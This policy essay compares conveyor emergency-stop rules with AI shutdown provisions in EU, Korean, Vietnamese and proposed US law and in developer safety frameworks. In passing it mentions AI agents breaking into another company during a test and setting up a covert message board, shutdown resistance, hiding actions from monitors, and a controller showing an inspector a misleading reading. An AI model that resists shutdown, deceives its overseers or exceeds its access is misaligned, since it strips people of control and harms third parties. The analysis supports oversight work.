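OSHA's rule for conveyors on construction sites, which J. J. Keller (2022) reprints, requires a stop at the operator's station, and another at the motor if the station is far away. It does not require one within reach of people walking beside the belt. After an emergency stop, the conveyor must not start until someone has reset the switch that stopped it, and a warning must sound before every start.

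### Feature by feature

The table compares these two conveyor rules with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, two AI laws and a bill in the US Congress. "None" means the provision itself has no such requirement, although another rule may. For example, MSHA requires monthly tests in coal mines.

| Feature | US conveyor rules | EU Machinery Regulation | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Korea, Article 60 | US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
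|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the controller | None | Partly: learning may not make safety limits dangerous | Only in a non-binding recital | None | None |
| Reach | Mines: a person falling on the belt, or railings instead. Construction: the operator's station | Visible and quickly accessible | Staff who oversee the system | None | None |
| Latching | Construction only | Yes | None | None | None |
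| Reset before restart | Construction only | Yes, and the reset must not restart the machine | None | None | None |
| Periodic testing | Construction only, through a 1957 code | Left to the maker's instructions | None | None | None, but an audit follows each order |
| Defined safe state | Motor off | Hazard stopped without creating new risks | Required but not defined | None | None |
| Named authority | None | None | The user's own overseers | Head of any central government agency | Secretary of Homeland Security |

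The machine rules cover the stop device in most detail, while the AI rules cover who may order a stop in most detail. A conveyor rule hardly needs to name an authority, because anyone who can reach the cord may pull it. With AI, the person who wants the stop and the person who can carry it out often work for different organizations, so somebody has to settle who gives the order, though the order achieves little if the stop doesn't work.

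### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its emergency stop requirements resemble ISO's. It also has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include a belt whose speed controller keeps learning in service.

Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. A learned controller could therefore vary the belt's speed, but it couldn't raise the speed at which the safety system cuts the power if doing so would endanger anyone.

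The regulation also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. This rules out a controller that holds the contactor shut, but doesn't clearly rule out one that shows the inspector a reassuring speed so that the inspector never gives the command. The requirement doesn't specify separate hardware for the stop, so manufacturers may choose how to meet it.

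Two other requirements address problems seen at the petrochemical plant and with the humanoid robot. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must keep evidence of any change to it, legitimate or not. A power failure also must not create a hazard, so a walking robot that falls on somebody when its battery dies would seem to break the rules.

The most useful requirement for AI may be that when machines work together, the emergency stop on one must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Otherwise, the belt that feeds a stopped conveyor could bury it in coal. For an AI agent, the related equipment would include a script that keeps deleting customer records after the AI provider cuts off the model.

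### Trained parts inside the stop

The Machinery Regulation allows learned components in safety functions. According to the European Parliament's summary, manufacturers must have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. They can usually assess ordinary conveyors themselves.

The assessors will have few detailed rules to follow. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, notes that no harmonized standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. Such standards normally explain how manufacturers can meet the law's general requirements.

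IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, is more discouraging. It sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they may fail. The 2010 edition marks the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at the three stricter levels and makes no recommendation for or against it at the lowest. The pull-cord that staff test every month has a 0.0017 probability of failure on demand, which falls in the range for level 2, where the standard does not recommend using AI this way. A designer can still use it after justifying the choice to an assessor. The entry covers only fault correction, and the committee wrote it before modern neural networks were common, so it gives little guidance on a learned sensor that triggers a shutdown.

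The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, an ordinary safety function protecting people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A pull-cord that stops a conveyor run by a learned controller is an example of the second. The report contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't breach it.

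### Europe's stop button, postponed

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, education or critical infrastructure, to let their human overseers interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The systems must then halt "in a safe state", a term the Act doesn't define, as Perez points out. A recital adds that they should be subject to constraints they can't override. This is close to the separateness of a pull-cord, but recitals only help to interpret a law.

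This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Its stated reasons include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A provider can keep selling a type of system that is already on the market by the date that applies to it, without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

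The same amending law exempts machines from most of the AI Act and requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets 2 August 2028 as the date by which these must apply. Depending on what the Commission writes, the result could be the first law to combine a latching emergency stop with the AI Act's rules on oversight.

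The agent that tidied a customer database overnight probably wouldn't need a stop button, because office housekeeping isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Perez finds that no public authority may press the button even for systems on the list. The company using the system must suspend it when the company has reason to think it poses a risk, and then inform the provider and the authorities. None of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

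### Korea can order a shutdown that nobody has to build

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

However, the science minister can only recommend, not require, that companies build the shutdown, so a company without one might well have good cause for not using it. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organization behind it, could handle a real emergency.

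Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. It mentions the older law's emergency shutdown only in a provision funding research into how to implement that shutdown.

### What the American bill would do

In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the government a more direct power. The Act would amend the law governing the Department of Homeland Security and require the department to write the detailed rules within 90 days and update them every year.

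Companies covered by the bill would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

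The bill counts interference with a lawful shutdown instruction as an incident, even if nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. It also counts a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The Secretary could therefore act on shutdown resistance without waiting for the ten deaths or $100 million in losses that the bill requires for some other incidents.

The verification step is better than anything in the EU's AI Act, but it comes after the emergency. The bill doesn't require regular tests of the four abilities, so a company might discover a fault only when it receives an order. It also doesn't require the stop to be out of the system's reach or set conditions for switching the system back on. The department's yearly rules could add some of these requirements.

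The reporting deadline is also long. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, while the attack on Hugging Face was over in less than five days. The company would be free to use its own stop sooner.

The bill might not have covered that attack, although Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill counts incidents only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and nearly all of them ran on a model it had not released. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company is no longer part of the test, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill.

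In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. California had considered a broader requirement in SB 1047, which covered training runs and modified copies under the developer's control as well as the model itself, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

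### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including laws, executive orders, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, both Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

Not all seven provide for an emergency stop. California's law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but other customers' copies keep running. The Chinese rules mainly let regulators suspend a service. By Perez's count, only the EU AI Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation.

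Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension.

None of the forty provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. No law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. Companies that share the work of running an agent have no duty to help one another stop it. Perez compares this with the response to the Conficker computer worm of 2008, when a voluntary coalition of security firms and internet companies had to contain the worm but could not force any member to act.

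### What developers have promised

Perez also concludes that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for stopping a model that is already running. These frameworks set out what companies will do as their models become more dangerous.

| Framework | Main commitment to stop or hold back |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Delay development and deployment as needed, in two of three scenarios about competitors |
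| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Halt further development at a critical level of ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

All three commitments concern what happens before a model is in use. They resemble a promise not to build a faster conveyor more than a cord beside the existing one. Even a "halt" can be partial. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued.

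Perez's finding holds for the frameworks, but companies also make commitments elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-minute procedure for severe alerts covers running models and is in some ways more specific than any of the laws, because it has a deadline and a default. However, it is OpenAI's own procedure, and the company can revise it.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard calls for developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long that would take to reach every endpoint, a detail the others could copy. That time is the software equivalent of a conveyor belt's stopping distance. But Perez notes that the standard assumes a way to interrupt the system exists and doesn't require anyone to build one.

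### Too little detail, or too early for it?

One reading is that AI law lacks the engineering requirements that machine law already has. Perez takes roughly this view and wants legislators to act now by requiring whoever controls a place where an agent can be stopped to maintain a working stop there. Under this proposal, the means of checking and carrying out a stop command would also be independent of the agent, which could not decide whether a valid command applies to it. These requirements are much like those an engineer might set for a conveyor's contactor.

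The other reading is that detailed rules would be premature while the systems keep changing. The EU's delay gives this some support, because legislators wrote the stop requirement before the standards behind it were ready. Detailed rules can also go out of date. OSHA's construction rule still refers to a conveyor safety code from 1957, which does limited harm because belts have changed slowly. Perez lists six places to stop an agent and adds another in a footnote, the shared software store that agents had turned into a message board. The July attack revealed this one, so a law that listed only the original six in June would have been out of date within weeks.

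The second argument is strong against rules that rely on lists and numbers. A 125-newton limit on the force needed to pull a cord lasts because human arm strength doesn't change from year to year. A limit on how many seconds an agent may keep running after a stop order would depend on how much the agent can do in a second, which changes with each new model.

The objection is much weaker against requirements that describe what a stop must achieve. A legislator doesn't need to know how a model works to require that a stop hold until a named person lifts it, that the agent have no access to it, and that somebody test it every month. OpenAI restarted its tests in July without knowing how significant the agents' message board was. A rule requiring someone to find out why a system needed stopping before restarting it would have applied, even though nobody had put message boards on a list.

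Some of these requirements would still need careful wording. A conveyor has one belt to restart, but a model family can have several saved versions, as OpenAI's did in July. A regulator would have to decide whether running another version counts as restarting the stopped system or starting a different one.
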